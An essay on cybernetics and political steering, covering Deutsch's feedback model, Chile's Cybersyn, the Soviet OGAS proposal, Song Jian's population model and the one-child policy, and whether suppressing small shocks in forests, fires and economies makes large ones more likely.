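Deutsch (1966), in *Learning Capacity and Creativity in Politics*, took a more successful case from the historian Arnold Toynbee. When Athens had more people than its soil could feed, it responded by producing olive oil and trading over long distances. Toynbee associated this with Solon's reforms. Solon also cancelled debts and freed Athenians enslaved by their creditors, so the city's successful response included taking from creditors to benefit debtors.

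### Measuring the scheme and choosing the helmsman

Deutsch believed that the elements of feedback could be measured, at least in principle, and expected computers to amplify intelligence in government. In practice, the measurements are difficult. Officials can estimate lag from the dates of the first report of a disease and the first order that responds to it, and they can check lead by comparing forecasts with events. Measuring load requires knowing what the target is. Learning capacity is even harder to measure, because it compares free resources with the responses a problem needs, and nobody knows what those responses are until the problem has arrived.

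Alker, who knew Deutsch and later studied his papers, found an unfinished attempt by Deutsch and Wiener to model how two nations respond to each other's policies. The file has 15 partly typed pages, five of them filled with matrix equations, and far too little data to estimate the equations. Powell's model of the US Congress names nearly fifty quantities, including a "propensity to invent", but her paper offers a diagram and a hypothesis to explore, with no estimates. Available counts can also mislead. Carradore cites the objection that the number of treaties between two countries is a poor guide to what the treaties do.

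Deutsch did better when he had good indicators. Katzenstein finds Deutsch's work on nationalism much richer in evidence than his work on power, and credits it with an early forecast of the split between China and the Soviet Union. This suggests that parts of the steering scheme could be measured for a particular service or crisis, though a single figure for a whole government's capacity to learn seems out of reach.

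The more serious objection concerns conflict. The image of a ship implies one captain and passengers who want to reach the same port. Seibel argues that political cybernetics mostly failed because society did not agree on where to set goals such as happiness or prosperity, and no amount of data could remove that disagreement. He adds that the theory's only requirement was to preserve and extend the capacity to learn, which he considers insufficient as a political ethic. Carradore objects that Deutsch treated revolution as a breakdown of the system and so risked a refined form of the conservatism he wanted to avoid. Katzenstein writes that Deutsch's historical work largely left out institutions, politics and power, but allows that *The Nerves of Government* discusses them at length.

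Deutsch had a partial answer in what he called the politics of growth. Carradore lists six areas in which a political system can develop: its human potential, its economy, its operating resources, its autonomy, the simplification of its strategies and its ability to change goals. Alker emphasises that Deutsch also wanted political integration to leave the integrated groups their autonomy and identity, and wanted large systems to resist their tendency to become preoccupied with themselves. These standards would count against a secret police that quickly learned how to silence a minority, because they include the autonomy of groups. Deutsch's measures of steering don't cover that autonomy, and a test of learning speed alone would not count against such a police force.

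The standards still do not specify who decides when they conflict. For example, a dam may add to a country's economy but destroy the autonomy of the people in the valley. A cybernetic account can show whether the valley's objections reach the ministry, how long they take to get there and whether anyone there is free to act on them, but not how much weight they deserve.

### What governments remember and forget

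More than sixty years later, Kattel raises similar questions about much faster information in his 2026 essay *How Do Governments Learn?* He argues that public organisations were mostly built to deliver "no surprises" but now face surprises almost constantly. They learn mainly through expertise and through feedback from people who use their services, he writes. Expertise is careful but slow, and the policymakers who asked for an evaluation may have left by the time it arrives. User feedback can arrive within days but is often narrow.

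Kattel brings questions of power into both accounts. Somebody decides whose knowledge counts as expertise, so the official case for a project usually includes an economist's model but rarely a caseworker's experience. User data omits people who never use the service or give up halfway, often because of inequality. In Deutsch's terms, a digital service can have a very short lag and still steer by the needs of the wrong population.

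The essay differs most from Deutsch on memory. Deutsch worried about governments that lost their memory and about those that trusted it over new information, while Kattel explains how forgetting can be useful. DARPA, the American defence research agency, rotates its programme managers partly so that old failures do not make everyone cautious. A ministry that hires consultants to do its analysis forgets in a worse way, because it gradually loses the ability to do the analysis itself. Kattel argues that the ministry, unlike DARPA, has given up control of its own learning. He also counts elections as a form of forgetting, because they let a country move on from its past conclusions. Elections can therefore work as goal-changing feedback even when nobody has proved the old goal wrong.

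Kattel thinks the important question is what starts learning and what suppresses it, such as budget rules and career incentives. The essay offers a few cases and no measurements, so it is more useful as a set of questions to ask an agency than as evidence about governments in general. One reader replied that it had left out all the learning people do to keep things exactly as they are. Civil servants, for instance, learn to apply "the Daily Mail test", asking how a hostile newspaper would report a decision. An office that is good at this steers very well by Deutsch's measures, because it notices trouble early, predicts where it will come from and makes small corrections in time.

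## Cybernetic planning in Chile, the Soviet Union and China

The British management consultant Stafford Beer thought that officials resisted change mainly because their institutions were badly designed. In 1971 the government of Chile gave him a chance to design better ones. Soviet cyberneticists had by then been asking for a national computer network to run the planned economy for about a decade. At the end of the 1970s, a Chinese missile scientist applied control theory to the question of how many children couples should have. The three projects differed widely in who set the goal, what officials measured and who could object.

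### Cybersyn, from the factory to the president

Salvador Allende, who became president in November 1970, wanted to make Chile socialist by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other firms. The historian Eden Medina (2014) describes in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* how hard these firms were to manage. Workers sometimes seized factories themselves, and fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's own list. The governing parties divided the managers' jobs among themselves with little regard for skill, and some workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

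Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in Corfo, the state development agency that ran the takeovers. He had read Beer's books and wrote to him in July 1971. Beer arrived that November with a five-level "viable system model" based on the human nervous system. Factories formed the lowest level, and the levels above them passed on information, managed daily operations, planned ahead and set the general direction. The top two levels were supposed to intervene only when the others could not handle a problem. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. He said "At last, the people" when Beer reached the top level, which Beer had meant for the president.

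To build the system, named Cybersyn, engineers first visited each plant and drew a flow chart of its production. They chose about five indicators to watch, such as the raw materials or energy the plant used. One was the share of workers absent that day, which the designers treated as a measure of "social unease". For each indicator, the engineers set a normal range and a recovery time, which was the time allowed for the plant to correct a fault by itself.

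Each plant sent its figures to Santiago once a day by telex, a machine that sends typed messages over a telephone line or radio link. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that the designers had time on only one large computer, but the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed.

A program called Cyberstride discarded the normal readings and estimated what the unusual ones meant. It used Bayesian statistics, in which new evidence changes the probability of each explanation. Suppose a plant that normally makes 100 tonnes a day reports 90. If the next readings are 100 and 101, the drop was temporary. Readings of 90 and 91 suggest a lasting drop, perhaps from a broken machine, while 80 and 71 suggest a continuing decline. The program could therefore warn of some problems before they became serious.

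The alert was meant to go first to the firm's own manager, who could deal with the problem however they chose until the recovery time ran out. If the reading was still abnormal, the alert went up to the committee for that industry, then to Corfo's general management and finally to its most senior officials.

A hundred plants with five indicators each would send 500 readings a day. If one reading in a hundred were abnormal, the managers would get five alerts, and if they solved four within the recovery time, the committees would get only one problem, which a small office could handle much more easily than 500 readings. This was Beer's answer to Ashby's law of requisite variety, since the plants would supply most of the responses themselves. How free they were to do so depended on the recovery times, and Beer called choosing these times "designing freedom". With no recovery time, every fault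 would go straight to the committees and the managers would have little to decide, while a recovery time of a year could let a plant run out of fuel before anyone in Santiago knew.

### What ran, and what it did in the strike

Much of the design was never used. An economic simulator, meant to let officials try out policies, stayed experimental. When its first tests against national statistics went badly, Beer's team blamed the delay in the statistics. A prototype operations room with seven chairs and large buttons for people who could not type was ready in December 1972 but never went into service. By May 1973 the network covered 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, or more than a hundred, by Allende's figures.

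Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled a much simpler routine than the one Beer had designed. Figures came in each afternoon, his office processed them, and the results went straight to Corfo's control room without notice to the managers concerned. If he remembered correctly, the plants did not get their recovery time, and Beer's claim that the system protected their freedom depended on that time.

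Cybersyn was most useful during a strike in October 1972, when some 40,000 truck owners tried to bring the economy to a halt. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials read about 2,000 telex messages a day. They learned which roads were open and where fuel was short, and used this information to direct about 200 trucks whose drivers were loyal to the government. The government survived, but the telex network was not the only reason, since Allende also brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. Officials decided what to do without relying on the statistical program, so although the strike is good evidence for the value of fast communication, it provides little evidence about automated control.

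After the strike, Corfo used the network to give the president a daily report on production and transport, based on figures a few days old. Such statistics had previously taken about six months to collect, so the network greatly reduced what Deutsch called lag.

The striking truck owners objected to the government's plans, and the network helped the government outlast them. This was stability in the sense of keeping the same rulers in office. But according to Medina, the strike was also meant to prepare the way for a coup, so it threatened Chile's constitution as well as its government. The army seized power on 11 September 1973.

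By then Flores and Beer had drawn opposite conclusions. Flores, now a minister, had decided that no information system could deal with runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit and the threat of violence. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption. He also planned to put meters in a sample of homes so that people could show approval or disapproval of political speeches as they watched them on television.

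### Beer's case and the charge of central control

Beer set out his general argument in *Designing Freedom* (1974), first given as radio lectures in Canada. He argued that existing institutions are the rigid machines, because people designed them for a world that changed more slowly. He called the time an institution needs to settle after a shock its relaxation time. A ministry that needs six weeks can recover between shocks that come ten weeks apart, but if they come every four weeks, it never finishes dealing with one before the next arrives. Officials in that position tend to treat everyone alike, because uniform rules save time. Beer thought governments were wasting computers on doing the old paperwork faster, when they could use them to build institutions that responded sooner and left more decisions to the people on the spot.

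The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek wanted something similar for different reasons. The two men met only once, at a symposium in 1960, but Hancock argues that both came to believe full human liberty required a self-organising world economy. They disagreed about how much of that economy anyone could design.

In January 1973 the Chilean weekly *Ercilla* attacked Cybersyn as Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and *New Scientist* in Britain published similar criticism. This exaggerated what Cybersyn collected, since five figures a day from a cement works reveal very little about anybody who works there. The critics had a better case against its structure. Beer accepted that the needs of one division must sometimes give way to those of others, and that only the top level could resolve such conflicts. So the government set the level of production, and the plants were free to choose their methods as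 long as total output matched it.

Factory workers had less say than Beer intended. He told the engineers to model each plant together with its workers' committee, since nobody understood a plant better than someone who had spent a lifetime in it. But the engineers often talked down to the workers or dealt only with the manager. One engineer complained to Beer in 1973 that managers accepted his work only as a way to make traditional management more effective. Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, was among the exceptions. Its staff used the production figures to argue for bonuses, but work on Cybersyn there stopped when the manager left.

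Beer warned that an old system of government that adopted only some of his tools could turn them into instruments of oppression. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. His warning supports his view that institutions matter more than machines, but it also weakens his claim to have designed freedom, because a ruler can adopt the telex network without the recovery times.

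### The network that Soviet ministries would not share

The Soviet Union already had the central planning that Beer's critics feared, but its planners worked from late and often false reports. The plan was also very hard to correct. If a mine missed its coal target, a steelworks and then a tractor factory might miss theirs.

Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv in 1962, wanted to put these flows of information on a network called OGAS. BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) quotes the historian Benjamin Peters describing it as "real-time, decentralised, hierarchical". The plan was decentralised in that thousands of local computing centres would be able to exchange data. It was also hierarchical, as regional centres and one in Moscow would stand above the local ones, and the Party would still set the goals.

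At a Politburo meeting in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full network. In Peters's account, he proposed more modest uses for computers, such as flashing lights in hen houses to make the hens lay more eggs. He had a strong reason to object, because the rival Central Statistical Administration stood to control the network and so gain power over his ministry. The leaders refused to fund a single network and let each ministry build its own computer systems, many of which could not work together.

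In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) treats Soviet proposals for a national computer network as political, though they seemed technical. The cyberneticists hoped to use the network to reform the government, but the government would decide how the network was used. A ministry that kept its own figures could hide a shortfall or bargain for an easier target, and a shared network would have made both harder.

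Beer was therefore right about this bureaucracy, which blocked a change that threatened its parts. This does not show that OGAS would have made the economy more flexible. The planned network was itself complex and rigidly directed, according to the Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*. Factory managers would still have had reasons to send false figures, and those figures would have reached Moscow faster. Ministers defending their departments could object, but the shoppers who queued for goods had no comparable way to reject the plan.

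### Song Jian's population equation

China's leaders did listen to a cyberneticist, Song Jian, who had studied control theory in Moscow and designed missiles. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) notes that he was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, a trusted science adviser to Mao Zedong. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's Red Guards had persecuted social scientists, but the army had partly protected weapons research. When Deng Xiaoping's government began to plan for economic growth, missile scientists therefore had prestige and computers that demographers lacked. Ridley writes that on a visit to Europe in 1978, Song learned over a beer of work by the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, who had treated the birth rate as a control theory problem.

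In simplified form, Song's model follows the number of people *x* of each age *a* from one year *t* to the next:

*x*(*a* + 1, *t* + 1) = (1 − *m*(*a*)) *x*(*a*, *t*)

births(*t*) = *β* × the sum over all ages of *k*(*a*) *h*(*a*) *x*(*a*, *t*)

Here *m* is the share of people who die at each age, *k* is the share who are women, and *h* is the share of a woman's lifetime births that she has at that age. The first line ages the survivors by one year. The second adds up the births, where *β* is the average number of children a woman has in her lifetime. To run the model, Song needed the present population by age and sex, the death rates and the usual ages of childbearing.

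The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the formulas were identical to those for missiles and only the inputs had changed. She was right about the attitude behind the model, but demographers and insurers had long used much the same bookkeeping. Control theory added the idea that *β* was a setting, like the angle of a rudder, which the state could choose to steer the population to a target.

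According to the article *One-child policy*, Song's long-run target was about 700 million people, at a time when China had nearly a billion. His group projected that the population would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each. If they had one child each from 1985, it would peak at a little over a billion soon after 2000 and then fall steeply.

A simplified example shows what such a target leaves out. Suppose a country has 1,000 million people, everyone lives to 90, and in each 30-year step the people who were under 30 at the start have one child per couple. The figures are in millions.

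| Year | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |
| 90 | 75 | 150 | 300 | 525 |

The total population first rises, because so many people are young at the start. In year 60 it is almost back where it began, so a government that watched only the total would see almost no change. But the population has gone from six young people for every old one to four old people for every young one.

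The timing is also difficult. The population eventually settles at 900 million if couples return to two children in year 30, and at 450 million if they return in year 60. To end up at 700 million, the government has to change course somewhere in between, while the population is still above a billion. It also has to be able to raise the number of births when it wants to.

### Who decided on one child

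Greenhalgh's article *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) traces the strict one-child policy to Song's work between 1978 and 1980. She argues that he arbitrarily modified the work of the Club of Rome, an international group that warned of limits to growth, to make a "Sinified cybernetics of population". He then used it to redefine China's population problem and persuade the country's leaders that one child for everyone was the scientific solution. The publisher's description of Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child* goes further and says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking.

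Critics of this account reply that politicians had largely made up their minds already. Average births per woman had fallen from about 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979, during a campaign with the slogan "later, longer, fewer", which asked for later marriages, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Ridley says that Mao generally left reproduction alone apart from this slogan, but the campaign had birth quotas, and officials pressed women hard to meet them. By 1979, before Song's projections reached a wide public, senior leaders such as Chen Yun were calling for one child per couple. Deng had also set a target for income per head, a figure that rises with a smaller population as well as with more output.

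The critics are right that Song did not invent the goal and could not have imposed it on anyone with a model. But Greenhalgh's account better explains why the leaders chose such an extreme version of it when fertility had already fallen by more than half. A projected population of 4 billion made a slower policy look reckless, and few people in the meetings could check the mathematics. The data were also poor, since China did not hold a modern census until 1982.

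Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Party school, objected in key meetings that many rural families would find having only one child unthinkable. Most villagers had no pension and relied on a son in old age. Liang lost the argument, but in 1985 he got permission to try a two-child rule in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's over the next two decades, though officials there still controlled when couples could have their second child. Ashby's arithmetic supports local trials of this kind, but the government did not adopt a two-child rule nationally for thirty years.

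Villagers could object mainly by disobeying. In 1983 the authorities responded with a campaign of more than 20 million sterilisations. Resistance did lead them to relax the policy somewhat the following year, but only after a great many people had suffered from it. Many provinces came to allow rural couples a second child if the first was a girl.

### The population that the policy left

In a 1980 open letter, the Party had promised that a different policy might be possible in thirty years. The government ended the one-child rule in 2015 and later allowed three children, but births did not recover as it had hoped. Miao reports in *China's population falls for fourth straight year* that China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1949. With 11.31 million deaths, the population fell by 3.39 million to 1.40489 billion, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level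 regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026).

*中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), in the business newspaper 第一财经, reports from official health figures that 15.9 per cent of people are now 65 or over, almost as many as the 16.4 per cent aged 15 or under. There were 111.5 newborn boys for every 100 girls, above the usual range of 103 to 107. Song's equation took the sex ratio as an input but did not let the policy change it, although parents allowed only one child had a stronger reason to abort a girl.

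The government now pays parents a child allowance, and The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* reports that raising births could cost around 180 billion yuan in 2026. SITA's *Čína zaznamenala rekordne nízku pôrodnosť, demografická kríza sa prehlbuje* cites a United Nations estimate that the population will fall to 800 million by the end of the century if the trend continues. That decline, which the government is spending heavily to prevent, would bring the population closer to Song's target.

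The one-child policy is only part of the reason. SITA also mentions the cost of raising children, long working hours and poor job prospects, and the birth rate is even lower in South Korea, which never had such a rule. But these causes also count against Song's model, because they show that the state could not set *β* at will. It did terrible harm in forcing *β* down, and it could not raise it again by decree.

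The total was also a poor variable to control. Food was closer to what Ashby called an essential variable, and grain harvests rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984, when the government let households farm for themselves.

### An empire that kept returning

In the same years, the historian Jin Guantao and his wife and colleague Liu Qingfeng instead used cybernetics to explain why imperial China, from the Qin unification in 221 BC to the fall of the Qing in 1912, had gone through so many rebellions and kept restoring the same order. Jin returns to this idea in his essay *An Ultrastable System*. The couple had worked it out in the 1980s and named it after Ashby's ultrastability.

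In their account, a peasant economy, an imperial bureaucracy and Confucian thought sustained one another. Confucian education produced the officials, the officials kept local landlords from breaking away, and taxes on the peasants paid for the officials. As a dynasty aged, officials became corrupt and large landowners absorbed small farms, so fewer households paid taxes. The state then raised taxes or failed to pay its armies, and eventually a rebellion overthrew the dynasty.

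The rebellion also removed many of the officials and landowners who had weakened the old dynasty. Confucian books and family clans survived, however, and the next rulers used them as a pattern for rebuilding, so collapse repaired the system without changing its design.

This differs slightly from what Ashby meant. When his homeostat passed its limits, it switched to new settings until one worked, whereas in Jin and Liu's account China rebuilt its old order. The two are compatible if China tried other arrangements first and they failed. After the Han dynasty fell in AD 220, for example, China was mostly divided for more than three and a half centuries before the Sui reunited it. But an order that takes that long to return might equally be a new one that its founders described in old terms.

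Jin and Liu called the society they described feudal, as Chinese Marxists generally did, and historians have challenged both that label and their explanation. Feng (2015) argues that the label is wrong because China from the Qin to the Qing did not resemble medieval western Europe. Liu (2015), in *The King's Power Dominating Society*, gives the ruler's power a much larger role, and sees nobles, officials and landlords as a structure that formed around it. On that view, the three parts were far from equal, and the order returned because whoever won the throne rebuilt the power that went with it.

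The claim of stagnation has held up less well. Under the Song dynasty, from 960, printing and paper money spread and trade grew greatly. The population rose from about 60 million in AD 2 to more than 400 million by 1850, partly thanks to crops from the Americas. The Song fell to conquerors from the north rather than to peasant revolt. Jin and Liu could answer that all this happened under an emperor with Confucian officials, which is largely true. Whether China stayed the same depends on which variables a historian chooses to track, just as whether a Chilean factory appeared stable depended on the five indicators engineers chose for it.

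Jin and Liu's thesis was also about the present. Salmenkari (2012), in *Using Feudalism for Political Criticism and for Promoting Systemic Change in China*, shows that writers debating feudalism in the official press between 1978 and 1982 used history to criticise contemporary society. Jin and Liu's readers could easily ask whether the revolution of 1949 had restored the old structure again. The television series *River Elegy*, which Jin advised, brought the thesis to a huge audience in 1988, and the government banned the series after the protests of 1989.

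## Whether suppressing small shocks causes large ones: forests and economies

Forests, lakes and economies allow a better test than imperial China of whether a controller that removes small disturbances makes a large one more likely, because there are many of them and some have long records. There was only one imperial China, so nobody can check whether a looser order would have collapsed less often. Critics of enforced stability often add that it slows growth, which is a separate claim with different evidence.

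### A ball in a basin

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling gave the first claim its best-known scientific form. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguished stability from resilience, which ecologists had treated as one property. Holling defined stability as a quick and smooth return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience as the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. An insect population that fluctuates widely from year to year can therefore have low stability and high resilience.

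A ball at the bottom of a basin rolls back when pushed, and steeper sides bring it back faster. The height of the rim determines how hard a push it can take before it rolls out into another basin. If the rim slowly wears down, the ball stays where it was, so an observer who records only its position will report no change every year until an ordinary push sends it over the edge.

Holling thought this had happened to the lake trout of Lake Michigan. The catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years and then collapsed, almost to extinction by the 1950s. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Lampreys were still very scarce at the time, but fishing already took about as many trout as the population could replace. Holling added that if the lamprey had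 not caused the collapse, something else would have. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because no one could observe how the trout would have fared without fishing.

The English lake Windermere comes closer to an experiment. Biologists began trapping perch there in 1939, and numbers fell drastically within three years. They removed none from the north basin after 1947, but the population had still not recovered when Holling wrote. He admitted that his examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

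### The budworm and the ageing forest

The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce. Eastern Canada had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and Holling's time, and between them the insect was very rare. Birds and parasites keep a small population down, but they can kill only so many caterpillars, so above a certain density most of the extra ones survive. In Holling's account, an outbreak requires both a mature forest full of fir and a run of unusually dry years. The outbreak kills much of the fir, which gives the spruce and birch it was crowding out room to grow, so repeated outbreaks keep all three kinds of tree in the forest.

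In 1978 Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and Holling put this mechanism into an equation. With simple numbers, a budworm population *N* changes at the rate

0.5*N*(1 − *N*/*K*) − 10*N*<sup>2</sup>/(100 + *N*<sup>2</sup>)

Here *K* is the number of budworms the foliage can feed, which increases as the trees grow. The second term is the number predators eat, which never exceeds 10 however many budworms there are.

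| Foliage (*K*) | Usual population | Outbreak starts above | Outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | no outbreak | no outbreak |
| 100 | 6.8 | 20 | 73 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 15 | 178 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 13 | 379 |

An inspector who counted budworms would see almost no change as the forest aged. But between the second row and the last, the threshold falls from 20 to 13 and the possible outbreak becomes five times as large. If dry summers add 10 budworms, the forest with *K* at 100 returns to normal, while the one with *K* at 200 has an outbreak. The inspector would have had to measure the foliage to predict this.

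The entomologist Tomo Royama disputed this account in 1984. He reanalysed the Canadian field data and concluded that the budworm follows a slow natural cycle, driven largely by parasites and probably disease, with no threshold to cross. If he was right, the budworm is a poor example of a basin becoming shallower unnoticed, though the equation still shows how that can happen.

Holling also cited thirty years of records on Canada's major forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely and survived extremes well, while those in mild climates were steadier but coped worse with a rare bad year. These insects had adapted to their climates over many generations, so the comparison does not show how quickly a controller would weaken a population by stabilising its environment.

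### How successful control weakens what it manages

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, applied the argument to the managers. An agency holds one variable steady, such as the number of insects or the level of a river. This reduces the natural variation that had kept the system resilient. Meanwhile, the agency works on making its control cheaper, and people build mills, farms and houses that depend on it. When a surprise comes, the system is more fragile and many more people have something to lose, so they demand still more control.

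In Holling and Meffe's view, the approach assumes that a problem is clearly defined, fairly simple and roughly linear, with effects proportional to their causes. It fails when managers apply it to a complex system they understand poorly. They proposed a "Golden Rule" that management should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The rule is sensible but difficult to follow, because managers often discover which variation was critical only after removing it.

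Budworm spraying fits their description quite well. From the 1950s, Canadian authorities sprayed large areas with insecticide, which protected the foliage and paper-mill jobs. In the model, protecting the foliage keeps *K* high, so the authorities had to go on spraying. But a newer programme in New Brunswick suggests that suppression can work if it starts early enough. Since 2014, crews there have looked for patches where caterpillar numbers are starting to rise and treated only those. In the programme's first years, the province largely escaped the damage that neighbouring Quebec suffered. The trees keep ageing, however, so crews have to keep looking for new patches.

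### What fire suppression does to fires

Foresters have long known that putting out a fire leaves fuel for a later one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, studied a second effect, which they called the suppression bias. Crews can easily put out mild fires but hardly stop extreme ones, so most of what still burns does so in extreme fires.

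Almost every landscape has had some firefighting, so researchers have no untouched forest for comparison. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated fires that started on random days of a 150-day season, each with its own wind and moisture. They ran every fire without suppression, with three strengths of ordinary suppression, and with a "progressive" policy of letting mild fires spread and attacking intense ones. Combining 1,000 fires, 25 levels of dryness, five policies and 40 repetitions gave 5 million simulated fires, and they ran another 5 million to test different amounts of fuel.

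| Result as conditions become drier | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires, at average dryness | 4% | 91% |
| Yearly increase in burned area | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Time for burned area to double | 39 years | 14 years |

Maximum suppression more than doubled, on average, the share of each fire that burned at high severity. It raised average severity by the same amount as 102 years of drying from climate change would have without suppression. The progressive policy reduced the high-severity share by about 17 per cent.

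Most of these figures describe the mix of fires rather than the total harm. Suppose that 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones, all the same size, break out in a year, and crews put out 81 of the mild ones. Severe fires then make up 53 per cent of the remaining fires instead of 10 per cent, although their number hasn't changed. In the simulation, earlier fires had no effect on later ones, and suppression could only slow a fire's spread, so it never made an individual fire larger. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduced the total area burned. Their simulation is good evidence that the fires left after suppression are mostly the worst ones. The claim that suppression causes those fires depends on unburned fuel building up, which the simulation deliberately excluded.

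How much fuel builds up under suppression depends on the forest. In the dry ponderosa pine forests of the American West, frequent ground fires used to clear out small trees, and decades of suppression left the forests crowded. Higher up, spruce and lodgepole pine often went a century or more without burning, then burned in hot, dry years. Tania Schoennagel, Thomas Veblen and William Romme argued in 2004 that suppression had changed the fuel much less in these higher forests. Kreider's group also points to protected areas, which tend to have less firefighting and milder, more varied fires, though these areas may also differ from other forests in other ways.

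Suppression did better in another simulation. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong, active firefighting in simulated Mediterranean landscapes cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent and also reduced the part burned by large fires. Without firefighting, more years of adverse weather raised the burned area by up to 64 per cent. The effect of suppression depends largely on whether crews can stop an intense fire, which Kreider and colleagues assumed to be almost impossible.

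Climate change makes fires worse regardless of how they are fought. John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused warming had nearly doubled the area of forest burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015. Warming also makes it harder to use the usual remedy, lighting small fires, which managers can do safely only in suitable weather. *Climate change is narrowing and shifting prescribed fire windows* concerns how warming restricts the periods of suitable weather in the same region.

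### Correcting an economy too late

In an economy, a controller can cause trouble just by acting at the wrong time, even if no hidden stress has built up. A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand engineer who became an economist in London, built a machine in 1949 that used coloured water to show how money moves through an economy. In a 1954 article on stabilisation policy, he treated government spending as a feedback controller.

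If a government spends in proportion to the current shortfall in output, a steady gap remains, as with the nursing index. Phillips showed that the usual remedy, responding to the sum of past shortfalls, tends to start new cycles because the government keeps stimulating the economy after output has recovered. Also responding to how fast output is changing dampens those cycles. In 1957 he used an electronic simulator to study the delays and found that a policy that stabilised the economy with one pattern of delay could destabilise it with another.

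Suppose output swings 10 points above and below its trend over an eight-year cycle. The government offsets half the swing it observes, but its action takes effect after a delay.

| Delay | Remaining swing |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 7.4 |
| 20 months | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 11.2 |
| 4 years | 15.0 |

With a delay of 20 months the policy leaves the swings as large as before, and with a delay of four years it makes both booms and slumps larger. Milton Friedman gave a general condition in 1953. A policy steadies the economy only if the correlation between its own swings and the original ones is below −*s*/2, where *s* is the size of the policy's swings divided by the size of the original ones. In the example *s* is a half, so the correlation must be below −0.25. A policy unrelated to the cycle has a correlation of zero, so it makes the swings larger.

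This is an argument against slow control, and in some ways it favours automation. For example, spending on unemployment benefits rises as soon as people lose their jobs, without waiting for a minister to recognise the recession.

### Why calm encourages borrowing

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that even well-timed stabilisation could lead to a later crisis. He divided borrowers by how much of their debt they can pay from income. "Hedge" borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan. "Speculative" borrowers can pay only the interest and have to renew the loan, while "Ponzi" borrowers cannot even pay the interest and depend on new loans or rising asset prices. After several years with few defaults, lenders accept smaller safety margins, and cautious firms earn less than their rivals. Speculative and Ponzi borrowers become more common, until a modest rise in interest rates forces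 many of them to sell assets at once.

A bank can follow this path while obeying a sensible rule. Suppose it keeps enough capital to survive a fall in prices three times as large as a normal month's movement. If prices normally move by 4 per cent a month, £12 million of capital supports £100 million of assets. If markets become calmer and prices move by only 2 per cent, the same capital supports £200 million. An 8 per cent fall would have cost the bank £8 million before and left it solvent, but would now cost £16 million and make it insolvent. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) describes such borrowing cycles as cases where short-term efficiency hides the long-term risk of collapse.

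Minsky supported government intervention in the economy. He thought large public budgets and a central bank ready to lend had prevented another Great Depression. But each rescue also encouraged more risky borrowing, so he wanted stricter limits on finance as well.

In 2018 Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer tested the idea on stock market records from 60 countries, some going back 211 years. A long period of volatility below its own trend predicted banking crises, most strongly when it had lasted about five years, and it also led to more lending and debt. The level of volatility did not predict crises. This is the best long-run evidence for Minsky's argument, although it does not distinguish calm that a government enforced from calm that came from luck.

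Leaving small shocks alone does not necessarily prevent large ones. Between 1836 and 1914, the United States had no central bank or national deposit insurance. Small bank failures were common, but the country still had severe panics in 1873, 1893 and 1907.

### Do steadier economies grow more slowly?

In 1995 Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey found that, across 92 countries between 1960 and 1985, economies with more volatile growth grew more slowly. If stability generally reduced growth, they should have grown faster. After allowing for differences in starting income, schooling, population growth and investment, the study found that a country whose yearly growth rate had a standard deviation one percentage point higher grew about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly. Erratic government spending also went with slower growth.

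The direction of cause is uncertain, since a war or a bad government can make growth both slow and erratic. In 2005, Viktoria Hnatkovska and Norman Loayza used data from 79 countries and found evidence that volatility itself harms growth, especially in poor countries with weak institutions. Most of the harm came from deep recessions rather than normal ups and downs. That supports preventing crises, but gives much less reason to smooth every small swing, and none if the smoothing makes a deep recession more likely.

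Jean Imbs found in 2007 that volatile countries grew more slowly but volatile industries grew faster. A country's total output can stay steady while its industries rise and fall, which fits Ashby's point that holding one thing steady usually requires others to vary. A government that protects every existing industry for stability gives up the growth associated with volatile industries.

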